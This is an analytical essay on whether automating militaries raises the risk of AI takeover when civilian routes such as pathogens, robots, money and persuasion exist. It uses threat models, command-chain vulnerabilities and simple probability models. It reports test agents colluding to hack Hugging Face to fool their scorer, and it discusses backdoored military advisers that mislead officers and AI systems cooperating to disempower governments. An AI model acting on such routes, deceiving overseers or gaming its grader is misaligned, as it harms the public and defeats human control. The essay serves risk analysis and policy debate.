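# Whether Military Automation Matters for AI Takeover When Civilian Routes to Power Exist

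## What an AI takeover would require

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, and people cannot reverse it. Most writing on the subject concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Writers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how it could happen in the physical world, and much of that disagreement is about the role of armed forces. Some think that handing weapons and command systems to AI is what would make a takeover possible. Others think it would change little, either because a capable AI could use civilian robots, biological weapons, money or persuasion instead, or because militaries will not hand over enough for it to matter.

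In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cotra (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Most took part to learn about the automated scorer that would grade them so they could fool it. Cotra, who took part in the outside investigation, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover.

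In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) agrees that such episodes deserve serious concern but doubts that they are precursors to an AI overthrowing governments by military force. Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company equipped with attack helicopters and drones, thinks the hard part is moving from computer networks to the physical world. Cotra's "halfway" is a personal impression based on the agents' motives and hacking feats. The agents acted only inside computers, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an AI could defeat an army.

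Overcoming an army requires hard power, which in the takeover debate usually means the ability to compel others by physical force, though scholars of international relations often include economic pressure. Military automation means replacing people with AI in weapons, targeting, planning or command. Which of these a military automates matters a good deal, because an AI that flies the aircraft and releases the bomb controls the weapon, while one that ranks targets for a human crew can only mislead the people who control it.

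Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that no single hack or illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's forces, because officers and soldiers exercise independent judgment in certain narrow circumstances. As autonomous systems replace those people, control can shift toward a single point of failure, a node in the command network whose compromise gives control of most of the force. A human-run force, by contrast, has weapons that still need people to launch, crew or authorise them. Steckler describes the US military as still human-run, since people operate most of its equipment and even its "AI-enabled" drones need someone to get them airborne.

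### Extinction, disempowerment and control of one country

People often use "takeover" loosely for several outcomes that would need different means. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) separates them carefully by breaking the case for concern into six premises about what happens by 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks conferring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help those plans. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently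 disempowered. Sixth, that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, roughly a drastic and lasting loss in the value of the future open to civilisation. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six premises hold at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

In Carlsmith's six-premise argument, a trillion dollars of damage is only the fourth premise, so an AI could do enormous harm and people could still contain it before it took over. None of the premises requires human extinction. Carlsmith compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to them even though no single person or institution rules the world. Similarly, many AI systems that compete and cooperate with one another could leave people with as little say as one dominant system could.

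Extinction would be harder to achieve. A pathogen or a war would have to reach everybody, including people on remote islands and in bunkers, and an AI with plans for afterwards would need machines to do the work that people now do in power stations and chip factories. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that large fractions of humanity would die in a takeover by misaligned AI but that literal extinction is unlikely. It describes itself as low-effort and very speculative. It also argues that whether the chance of extinction given takeover is 10 percent or 90 percent should make little difference to what anyone does now, since the goal in either case is to prevent takeover.

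Lasting disempowerment can leave most people alive, but it requires the AI to hold its position permanently against every later attempt to undo it by any government that still has the means to try.

Taking control of a single country requires less. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project could use advanced AI to take power, helped by an AI workforce loyal only to them or by AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. People would end up in charge after such a coup, so it would not be an AI takeover, but it shows that command of one state's forces can be worth seizing for its own sake, whether by people or by AI.

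An AI could also take over one country as a step towards taking over the rest. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that secretly governs its first country through human puppets while it builds robots to replace human labour. The country is most exposed to foreign strikes during this phase, which also gives other AIs time to take other countries. So an AI that controls one country must still deal with armed forces, and may have given foreign ones a reason to act.

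### Where physical force comes in

AI systems run on computers in buildings that draw electricity from a grid on some state's territory. If people discover that an AI is gathering power against their wishes, they can cut the electricity, send police to the building or, at the extreme, bomb it. To keep the power it has taken, an AI must therefore ensure that people with weapons cannot or do not stop it. This is the main reason most takeover stories include a step where the AI gains physical force. In the version by Cotra that Steckler quotes, rogue agents come to control the AI company that runs them and the development of its later systems. Governments and militaries may by then depend fully on those systems, "making it possible to seize hard power."

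Carlsmith points out that an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to eradicate, and that people might have to shut down the internet to do it. But an AI that survives by hiding from governments is still a long way from controlling humanity's future.

Carlsmith lists eleven factors and mechanisms that would affect whether an AI's bid for power succeeds. The AI might improve its capabilities, keep its activities secret, hack into other systems, and acquire computing power to run more copies of itself, which might coordinate better than human groups do. It could also earn, invest or steal money; pay, persuade or coerce people to work for it; and exert social influence, for example by slanting political debate or backing a party or dictator. The remaining three factors are automated infrastructure, the development of new technology, and destructive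 capacity.

Carlsmith mentions weapons under automated infrastructure, new technology and destructive capacity. Automated infrastructure includes weapons systems and drones, but also factories, laboratories, vehicles and electrical grids. The same reasoning applies to all of these, since an AI can more easily control machinery that runs without people than machinery that needs their labour. New technology could include advanced weaponry. Destructive capacity ranges from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to mass surveillance and attacks on food, water or air. A state's own automated arsenal is therefore one item among many, which gives some support to the view that an AI would still have plenty to work with if that arsenal were removed.

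A takeover would be harder than the length of this list suggests. Carlsmith offers the list partly to show that getting from seeking power to holding it is "non-trivial", and notes a limit on most of the entries. Hacking skill is useful only relative to the defences in place at the time. Chip factories cost billions of dollars. Research can need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and large facilities are hard to hide. The entries also serve different purposes. Money and computing power, for example, are resources that an AI would have to convert into something else before they could help it stop a tank.

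Carlsmith adds that an AI's central route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as supplying valuable goods and services. If misaligned systems came to drive most of the world's scientific and economic growth, the human position would be tenuous even without any violence. This is the strongest argument that a takeover needn't involve force, but it postpones the question of force more than it removes it. A population that depends on AI can still decide to break with it and accept the resulting harm. As long as its soldiers would carry out that decision, the loss of control is reversible and falls short of a takeover. The peaceful route ends in a takeover only if people never try to break with AI, or no longer have the force to do so by the time they try.

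If it did come to fighting, Carlsmith sees advantages on both sides. An AI might have no "return address" to threaten with retaliation, might be immune to weapons that kill people, and could keep backup copies of itself. People would benefit from infrastructure suited to human use.

### Three ways of dealing with armed forces

According to Steckler, a physical takeover would require an AI that aims at it and can defeat or deter militaries, and people careless enough to give it the power to do so. Steckler divides the possible approaches into three, which an AI could combine.

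An AI could seize existing military equipment, either to defeat the armed forces or to leave them unable to fight back. In the most common version, it takes over drones and other systems that the military built and put under AI control. It could also build a new arsenal using its own autonomous factories, existing automated factories, or people it has persuaded to do the manufacturing. Or it could get militaries to stand down. Political or military leaders might order this in response to threats, extortion or coaxing, and their subordinates would have to comply. Control of a single asset, such as the US nuclear arsenal, might also make resistance look too dangerous.

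The nuclear example shows that these approaches overlap, since an AI would have to capture part of the arsenal to make the rest stand down. The share of the military that is automated can therefore be the wrong measure, because a small share of the weapons could be enough if they could make the others stand down.

Military automation bears most directly on taking the existing arsenal. The civilian routes, meaning ways to decisive power that do not begin with control of a state's weapons, mostly fall under the other two approaches:

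- Civilian robots and factories belong with building a new arsenal. An AI could also turn robots already in use against people, which resembles capturing an arsenal except that the owners are companies and households.
- Biological weapons are an awkward fit. A pathogen is something the AI would have to make, so it counts as a new weapon, but it would work by killing or disabling the people who crew a human-run force while leaving the equipment untouched. As a threat, it would be a means of getting militaries to stand down.
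- Money does nothing to an army directly. It pays for factories, laboratories, bribes or mercenaries, and so feeds whichever approach the AI has chosen.
- Persuasion belongs mainly with standing down, though an AI could also use it to recruit workers, or to convince a government that it ought to automate its forces.

The last possibility is hard to classify as either a civilian or a military route, because an AI that persuaded a defence ministry to hand over its weapons would gain military power by civilian means.

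Steckler argues against all three approaches on the grounds that each requires many unlikely events. No single obstacle is insurmountable, in Steckler's view, but the improbabilities compound. That reasoning is sound for any one approach, where every step has to succeed. But an AI needs only one approach to work, so each additional option raises the total probability of a takeover. The increase is much smaller if the same obstacle, such as the time it takes to build things in the physical world, would block all of them.

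### What it means for military automation to matter

Military automation matters to the extent that it changes the risk of AI takeover. Assessing this means comparing two worlds that both contain capable AI, civilian robots, laboratories, financial markets and persuadable people. In only one of them have militaries handed weapons and command to AI, or might they do so. Showing that an AI could seize power with an automated army does not establish that automation matters, because the same AI might have succeeded without one.

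In a simple model, let *c* be the chance that an AI takes over by civilian routes alone, *h* the chance that militaries automate enough for their weapons to be worth capturing, and *s* the chance that an AI then succeeds by capturing them. If the civilian and military routes succeed or fail independently, the total risk is *c* + (1 − *c*)*hs*. Without military automation the risk is *c*, so automation adds (1 − *c*)*hs*.

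That quantity can be small for two unrelated reasons, and people who say military automation matters little may mean either. The first reason is that other routes suffice, so *c* is already close to 1. On this view, an AI able to subvert an army's command network could as easily hire mercenaries or have someone make a pathogen. The second reason is that militaries will never hand over enough control, so *h* is close to 0.

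Invented numbers show how far apart these positions are. Let *s* be 0.5 throughout. Someone who thinks other routes suffice might put *c* at 0.9 and *h* at 0.8, in which case military automation adds 4 percentage points, for a total risk of 94 percent. Someone who thinks militaries will hold back might put *c* at 0.1 and *h* at 0.05, in which case it adds about 2 points, for a total of roughly 12 percent. Both would consider automation a minor part of the risk, but the first expects a catastrophe that no arms-control treaty would prevent, while the second thinks catastrophe unlikely and would worry about something else. Steckler, for example, urges attention to the harm that poorly controlled military AI could do well short of a takeover. If *c* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.8, however, automation adds 36 points and is a major part of the risk.

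The independence assumption is too simple. The skills that would let an AI capture an arsenal would also help it along the other routes, so if the civilian routes fail, the military one is likelier to fail too, and the formula overstates the difference automation makes. The formula also understates that difference, because it leaves out the possibility that an automated military might fail to intervene against a civilian route that a human-run force would have interrupted. Automation could even lower the risk. Carlsmith expects a future AI to face much better defences than those of 2021, including some that use AI people have managed to keep on their side, and these defences could include automated forces that stayed under human control.

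A single probability also leaves out timing. Military automation could lower the capability threshold, the lowest level of AI ability at which a takeover would probably succeed. Takeover could then become possible sooner, even if a later and stronger AI would not need military automation. A delay of a few years would matter if people used the time to learn how to control the systems they were building.

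Timing also matters for the claim that militaries will never hand over enough. Its main support is Steckler (2026), *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study that uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks to military AI. According to GovAI's summary of the study, which has the same title, AI already has a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, but wider adoption could prove hardest for physical autonomous systems. Those are the systems an AI would most need to capture, so the finding counts against an early seizure of the arsenal. But the barriers slow adoption without ruling it out, and the political pressure is toward speed. The White House wants to "aggressively adopt" military AI, and the Pentagon has ordered itself to become an "AI-first" force. The study also covers only one country's military, so it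 supports the claim that the United States won't hand over enough soon much more strongly than the claim that militaries never will.

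## How automating the military could make takeover easier

In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Khursheed and Turner (2026) argue that military automation is an enabler, meaning a condition that makes takeover possible sooner or for a less capable AI. They start from how hard it is to acquire weapons. Their central point is that armed forces, through ordinary procurement, give an AI weapons it would otherwise have to seize, and so lower the ability it needs. Steckler rejects the conclusion but cites the post as a summary of how people in AI safety imagine a takeover.

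An AI that starts without weapons has to obtain factories, materials and labour, produce weapons in large numbers, and hide or defend the project until it is ready. People could notice at any stage. A military that automates takes most of these steps for the AI. It pays for the machines, arms and maintains them, stations them where they would be useful in a fight, and gets people used to them. Then it puts software in charge of them. If that software is a misaligned AI, or a misaligned AI can gain access to it, the AI only has to use the weapons for another purpose.

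Replacing a pilot with a drone adds a weapon that software could turn against the military and also removes a person who might have fought back. If a share *a* of equally strong units is automated and an AI captures all the automated ones, the ratio of its strength to that of the remaining units is *a*/(1 − *a*). At 20 percent automation the AI is outnumbered four to one, at 50 percent the sides are even, and at 80 percent the AI has a four-to-one advantage. Real units are not equally strong and an AI would probably not capture every automated one, but the ratio does rise faster than the automated share.

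How much military automation matters depends on how capable the AI is. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith points out that classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would hardly need a government's drones. A weaker AI has to weigh its chance of winning against what it would lose by failing. If it expects people to retrain or delete it after a failed attempt, a 5 percent chance of success may not be worth the risk, but a 60 percent chance may be. Military automation could therefore make an attempt more likely as well as more likely to succeed.

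### From many commanders to one

Capturing weapons one at a time would be slow and conspicuous. Torges explains how an AI might get a large part of a force at once, starting with how orders pass down the chain of command. For example, a commander at the top decides to take and hold an island. Officers at each level break the order into smaller ones for their subordinates, until one crew has coordinates to steer for, another is preparing a landing craft and a third has a target to attack. The commander specifies almost none of these details, and controls tens of thousands of people only because everyone in between recognises the commander's authority and does their part faithfully.

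People in this chain also have some room to disobey. A unit can question an order that doesn't fit what it sees on the ground. Officers can delay carrying out a reckless command, or refuse one they judge "manifestly unlawful". Torges calls this independence a safety valve. Militaries limit it because an army whose members used it freely would split into parts working against each other. But it means that someone who corrupts a headquarters doesn't automatically gain control of everything below it.

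Replacing soldiers with machines that obey perfectly removes a safeguard, because soldiers can refuse orders. Torges sees this replacement already under way at the lowest level of the force, in "loyal wingman" programmes such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, where one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones. The drones replace human wingmen, who could have hesitated or refused. One level up is the drone mothership, which takes an objective such as suppressing the air defences in a sector and works out the movements and attacks of each drone in its swarm. A person still gives the mothership its task but no longer directs the drones. In principle, militaries could repeat this at every level until one person commands a network of machines that divides any order into tasks and carries them out.

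Militaries have good reasons to want automation. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in an interview that the dramatic change is in command and control more than in the drones themselves. Swarms could attack from several directions at once and respond to an enemy faster, and with coordination on a larger scale, than people can. Automating command would therefore benefit militaries most, but it would also remove the most independent judgment.

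The danger rises well before the last officer leaves the chain of command. According to Torges, it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, since a handful is much easier to compromise than a thousand. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten nodes each control a tenth of the force, an attacker needs at least five of them, and each node has a 10 percent chance of being compromised in a given attempt. If the nodes fall independently, the attacker succeeds about once in 600 attempts, compared with once in ten if a single node controls everything. Ten nodes running copies of the same flawed model may be hardly safer than one, because whatever compromises one copy could compromise them all.

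A foreign state could exploit this concentration by hacking, and an insider could use it for a coup. Torges also raises the possibility that the autonomous nodes are themselves misaligned. This is the purest version of the enabler argument, because a misaligned AI already in command has to conceal its aims until it controls enough of the force, but doesn't have to break into any system.

Torges looks to nuclear weapons for remedies because nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. They developed three types of safeguard. *Integrity of command* means the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires cryptographic authentication and hardened communications. *Containment* limits how much of the force any one node can reach and avoids a vulnerability that all nodes share. *Soundness of command* checks the orders themselves, either by requiring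 more than one party to authorize the use of force or by having lower nodes refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and often to resist soundness, which constrains it. This is somewhat reassuring about AI takeover, because the safeguards commanders would welcome are the ones that protect against hackers and misaligned systems. But authentication can only establish that an order came from an authorised node, so it would not stop orders from a misaligned AI that is itself an authorised node. Protection would then depend largely on containment, which a military could undermine just by buying the same model for every command.

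The Pentagon has a commercial reason to avoid relying on a single AI supplier. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department and that he wanted all the AI companies on the same terms "because I need redundancy". Using several suppliers would also limit the damage if one model went wrong, as long as the others didn't go wrong in the same way.

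### How little force a coup needs

A small part of a military can be enough to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that military coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers. Five battalions of 800 would be 4,000 people, or 0.2 percent of a military with 2 million troops. Which units an AI controlled could therefore matter more than how many, and a few automated units near the capital might be more useful for a takeover than a fleet of drones overseas.

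This evidence comes from coups by people, so it applies imperfectly to AI. Soldiers often stay in barracks during a coup because the new government will be made up of other people, perhaps their own officers, and because resisting means shooting colleagues. If an AI openly seized a capital, every remaining unit would have a strong reason to fight, and would be shooting at drones rather than colleagues. The figure of a few battalions therefore applies mainly to an AI that hides behind a human leader, because the rest of the army would see an ordinary coup and have the usual reasons to stay out of it.

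### When rival militaries all depend on AI

Even a successful coup would leave foreign armed forces as a backstop. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that this backstop might fail. Cotra reasons that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it to find and patch vulnerabilities as fast as other AI systems can discover them. Cotra expects that every military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other AI-run militaries.

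Companies would probably train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and the training could easily create incentives to undermine human control. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, Cotra thinks they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the two systems had different goals. Each could gain more from sharing power with the other than from continuing to serve its own side. The scenario *AI 2027* includes such a deal.

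If Cotra is right, arming against a rival's AI adds to the force that could turn on both countries. But this is the most speculative part of the enabler argument. Two misaligned systems would have to make contact across networks that both sides defend, and trust each other to keep a bargain that nobody could enforce. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found one another and cooperated without permission, but they all belonged to one company's test, so they are weak evidence about what rival systems would do.

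Dependence matters even if it never leads to such a deal, because it takes away the option of switching the AI off. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how the US Army's Patriot missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were "in the loop" both times but didn't understand what the system was doing, partly because of the automation. After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot offline, which it could do because it could manage without the system. But a military that needed AI to hold off another country's AI would have to choose between a system it distrusted and no defence.

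The US military showed a milder form of dependence in early 2026. The US government banned Anthropic's Claude models across its agencies after a dispute in which the company wanted guardrails against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The armed forces still used Claude in the attack on Iran, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. The Pentagon then called for Claude to be removed from military operations within six months. Removal was possible because other companies were eager to replace Anthropic, but it was not immediate.

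Cotra also describes a danger that could arise without misalignment. If one company's AI far outclassed all others, law enforcement and the military might have to rely entirely on that company. If the AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, relying on it would be like having a government staffed by foreign double agents. A misaligned model from the same company would be in the same position. Cotra's proposals include requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking that they do. If this training worked, it would give machines a little of the independence that Torges fears they will lack.

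### What militaries had handed over by late 2026

All of this depends on militaries giving AI control of weapons. Most of the military AI that made news in 2026 only gave advice, which a person still had to act on.

The main example is the Maven Smart System, command software made by Palantir that the United States used in the war with Iran. Military Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that in the first 24 hours the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the US hit more than 1,000 targets. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, described tools such as Claude sifting satellite and signals data far faster than people could, to flag potential targets for commanders. On these accounts, AI played a large part in choosing targets, but commanders still decided whether to strike.

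One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, mostly children. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) attributes the strike to outdated data in the system. Former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The two accounts are compatible. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is at least one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets in parallel and prepare some in advance, but that pace still leaves little room to question any one of them.

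People with the skills to check targets may also be scarce. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, calling targeting a moribund career field. He said it was already hard to find people for the job by 2017. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

An AI system that only gives advice can come close to having control if nobody examines that advice. According to reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Keating cites, Israeli personnel in the early days of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying people to bomb. They did so despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 percent of the time.

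In spring 2026, unexamined AI advice nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a report circulating in the military that wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, the kind of document commanders are used to trusting, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft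 were in the air before officials looked harder at the report and stopped the operation.

The chatbot contributed one false belief, which the ordinary chain of command acted on, and it controlled no ship or aircraft itself. People in that chain also caught the error, though late, which counts in favour of Torges's safety valve.

Clear examples of AI controlling weapons are harder to find. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes AI-enabled lethal autonomous weapons as "already deployed worldwide", on land, at sea and in the air. But its examples range from drone swarms to battlefield planning platforms, so they include software that helps people make decisions as well as machines that attack. Collaborative Combat Aircraft come closer to AI control of weapons, though a pilot directs them from nearby.

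Even a little control would matter most over nuclear weapons. An internal Pentagon memo suggested that the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. The AI's work there could range from summarising documents to analysing warnings of an attack, and the memo isn't evidence that an AI could launch a missile. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should not have that authority.

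The US military plans to automate more than it has so far. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force". Xinhua reported in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) that the Pentagon had also requested $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, as part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare. The request may not be fully funded, and part of the money would go toward shooting drones down.

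The command is meant to speed up buying because the existing system isn't keeping pace with technological change, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Containment depends heavily on whether those components buy the same control software. A central buyer would find the same software for all of them cheaper and easier to run.

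Congress could limit the handover by setting a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) recommends in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). ARI warns that Congress is moving more slowly than the Pentagon, which wants to adopt AI at "wartime speed". A legal minimum would keep some people in a position to refuse an order, but it would do little to stop them from rubber-stamping what the AI proposes.

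### Steckler's objection

Steckler thinks people who worry about this overlook what a military physically consists of. The United States has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of fighters, bombers and tanks, hundreds of warships, and millions of small arms. People operate and physically secure nearly all of this equipment, and it generally isn't connected to the internet.

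Steckler's company, one of hundreds, had roughly $400 million worth of equipment. In Steckler's judgment, a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. To make such a force vulnerable, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with technology that is still theoretical.

Today's "AI-enabled" drones would give an AI little force it could use on its own. Pilots fly most of them, and the AI they carry is built for particular tasks, unlike the general-purpose models that people worry might scheme. Someone has to switch on a small first-person-view drone by hand before it can fly, and crews launch larger attack drones from catapults. Even an AI with perfect control of the software would need people to get many of these drones into the air.

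This is hard to dispute as a description of the US military in 2026. It rules out the simplest version of the enabler argument, in which an AI takes over by hacking the arsenal, but not the version Khursheed and Turner defend, which concerns what happens if militaries hand much more control to AI. Steckler doubts they will, because bottlenecks slow any change in an organisation this large. If those bottlenecks persist, little of the automation that the argument depends on will happen.

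### What an AI could do despite the crews

Some of the obstacles, such as the size of the force, are weaker than they look even without further automation. An AI attempting a coup would need to capture only a small part of the force and keep the rest from acting in time, and troops at 750 foreign bases are far from the capital. Even fully working equipment might not help them, because Torges's point about orders also applies to the defenders, who stop acting as one force when they can't tell which authority is genuine.

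However, a small force is enough only if it is ready to fight, and today even a few battalions' worth of drones would need people to prepare and launch them.

Launch crews are a check only if they know something is wrong. A crew that receives a routine order through the usual channel will load a drone onto the catapult because that is its job. If an AI controls the command system that issued the order, the crew will help the AI without knowing it. Narrow AI in the drone wouldn't stop this either, because a simple guidance program flies to whatever coordinates it receives. The worrying system would be a general-purpose model that chooses those coordinates. The protection in this case is a person who knows enough about the mission's purpose to object.

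Being offline helps protect military equipment, but it helps less for equipment such as warships, which carry satellite terminals. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, also reports that Anthropic had caught an Iran-linked user directing Claude to look for vulnerabilities in shipboard terminals, communications equipment and industrial control systems. Looking for vulnerabilities is far short of taking over a ship. Even an attacker who compromised a ship's communications might only be able to mislead the crew or cut it off from its commanders, and the ship would still have its crew and working guns.

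The most important reply is that an AI might not need to hold weapons if it can steer the people who do. The best evidence for this is the Chinese ship incident, in which a single unintentional chatbot error was enough to get armed Americans ready to board a nuclear power's ship. Keating calls it a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system reports and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites Wharton research in which people followed an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

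A misaligned adviser could exploit this deliberately. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of models that behave normally in testing but act against their operators' intent when a particular trigger appears in use, for instance by targeting allied forces. An adviser might also mislead officers more subtly, by changing how data are interpreted. Command platforms combine huge amounts of data using built-in definitions of what the data represent, and War on the Rocks carried a warning that vendors or AI agents could change those definitions faster than anyone could review them. Officers might then reason carefully from a false picture of the battlefield and see no reason to use their right to refuse an order.

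Inconsistent adoption of AI offers some accidental protection against takeover. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The lack of a standard helps explain how the false report got so far. But the variety of systems also makes it harder for one model to deceive everyone at once, and analysts elsewhere can notice that their own information doesn't match. If the Pentagon standardised its software to fix the verification problem, it could lose this protection.

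An AI adviser that steers soldiers by deceiving them faces limits that an AI controlling machines does not. Each lie must fit what the soldiers can see and lead them to do something they consider part of their job. Soldiers will attack a supposed enemy on bad intelligence. Getting them to help an AI govern their own country is much harder, and would depend on persuasion rather than a false target list. An adviser could more plausibly start a war or distract an army from events elsewhere.

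People can also withdraw their trust. If the boarding had gone ahead, it might have been a disaster, but the crew would still have controlled every weapon and could have stopped taking the chatbot's advice the next day. An AI that commanded the aircraft directly could keep using them even after everyone knew what it was doing.

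## When civilian routes would make military automation irrelevant

Military automation could make no difference to when an AI takeover becomes possible, even if Khursheed and Turner are right that automated weapons would let a less capable AI take over. If a civilian route requires even less capability, AI will reach that level first, whether or not the army has automated anything.

A simple model shows when that happens. It is only an illustration, because ability isn't really a single quantity and nobody has measured what any route requires. Suppose AI ability sits on one scale, with a capability threshold for each route. A takeover becomes feasible when ability reaches the lowest threshold. Automating the military lowers the military threshold, but this matters only if that threshold ends up below all the others. If it does, it brings the danger forward by

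(lowest civilian threshold − military threshold) ÷ yearly growth in AI ability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI needs a capability score of 80 to take over using pathogens, 85 using persuasion, 90 using robots and 95 using money. The military route requires 120 while people still crew the weapons. If automation lowers that to 60, takeover becomes possible 20 points earlier, which is two years if AI gains 10 points a year. If automation lowers it only to 85, the military route becomes much easier, but the earliest possible takeover date doesn't change, because an AI at 80 could already use a pathogen.

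Military automation can therefore cancel the benefit of closing a civilian route. Suppose better disease surveillance raised the pathogen threshold from 80 to 110. With human crews on the weapons, this would delay the danger from 80 to 85, where persuasion becomes enough. With an automated arsenal, takeover would already be possible at 60, so better surveillance would not delay it.

### How fast AI improves, and how fast armies do

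AI would close the same 20-point gap in two years if it gains 10 points a year, and in six months if it gains 40. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes the reverse effect. The leading AI companies are now a few months apart and have similar models, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability. By the same reasoning, AI would close any fixed gap in ability very quickly. Someone who expects this acceleration can therefore consider military automation unimportant without believing that the civilian routes are easy.

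The formula also assumes that the military has finished automating by the time AI can exploit it. Suppose AI capability is 40 today and rises 10 points a year, reaching the automated-military threshold of 60 in two years and the pathogen threshold of 80 in four. If the military finishes automating in year three, the danger arrives one year earlier than it would through the pathogen route alone, but if it finishes in year five, the danger arrives no earlier.

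Steckler gives reasons to expect the later date. Some US Army units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made cavalry horses obsolete, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. But both examples involve replacing old equipment. Once a force has drones and networked command software, putting a more capable model in charge of them could take much less time than buying them did.

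### Adding up the chances

An AI just above a threshold could still fail, so giving each route a probability is more realistic than using a threshold. Suppose robots and pathogens each have a 10 percent chance of producing a takeover, and money and persuasion together have a 5 percent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of takeover. Adding a military route with a 20 percent chance raises the total to 38 percent. If the civilian routes together already gave a 95 percent chance, the same military route would raise the total only to 96 percent.

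However, the routes share causes, so they aren't independent. The next table keeps the chance of each route the same and changes only how the routes depend on one another.

| How the routes are related | Civilian routes only | With the military route | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 38% | 15 points |
| All depend on one coin toss | 21% | 33% | 12 points |
| The easier route works whenever a harder one does | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
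| No two routes work in the same circumstances | 25% | 45% | 20 points |

The coin toss stands for something like whether the AI is misaligned. If it comes up heads, every route has double its usual chance of working, and if it comes up tails, none can work. The routes then succeed in the same cases more often, so the military route adds less.

In the third row, success depends on a single factor such as ability. This is the threshold model with uncertainty about where the thresholds lie. The military route adds 10 percentage points only because it is the easiest of the four. If its chance of success were 10 percent or lower, it would add nothing.

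The last row is more plausible than it looks. A government frightened of AI might lock down laboratories and restrict civilian robots while racing to automate its own forces, and another might do the opposite. The military route would then tend to be open where the civilian routes were closed, so its risk would add almost entirely to the risk from civilian routes.

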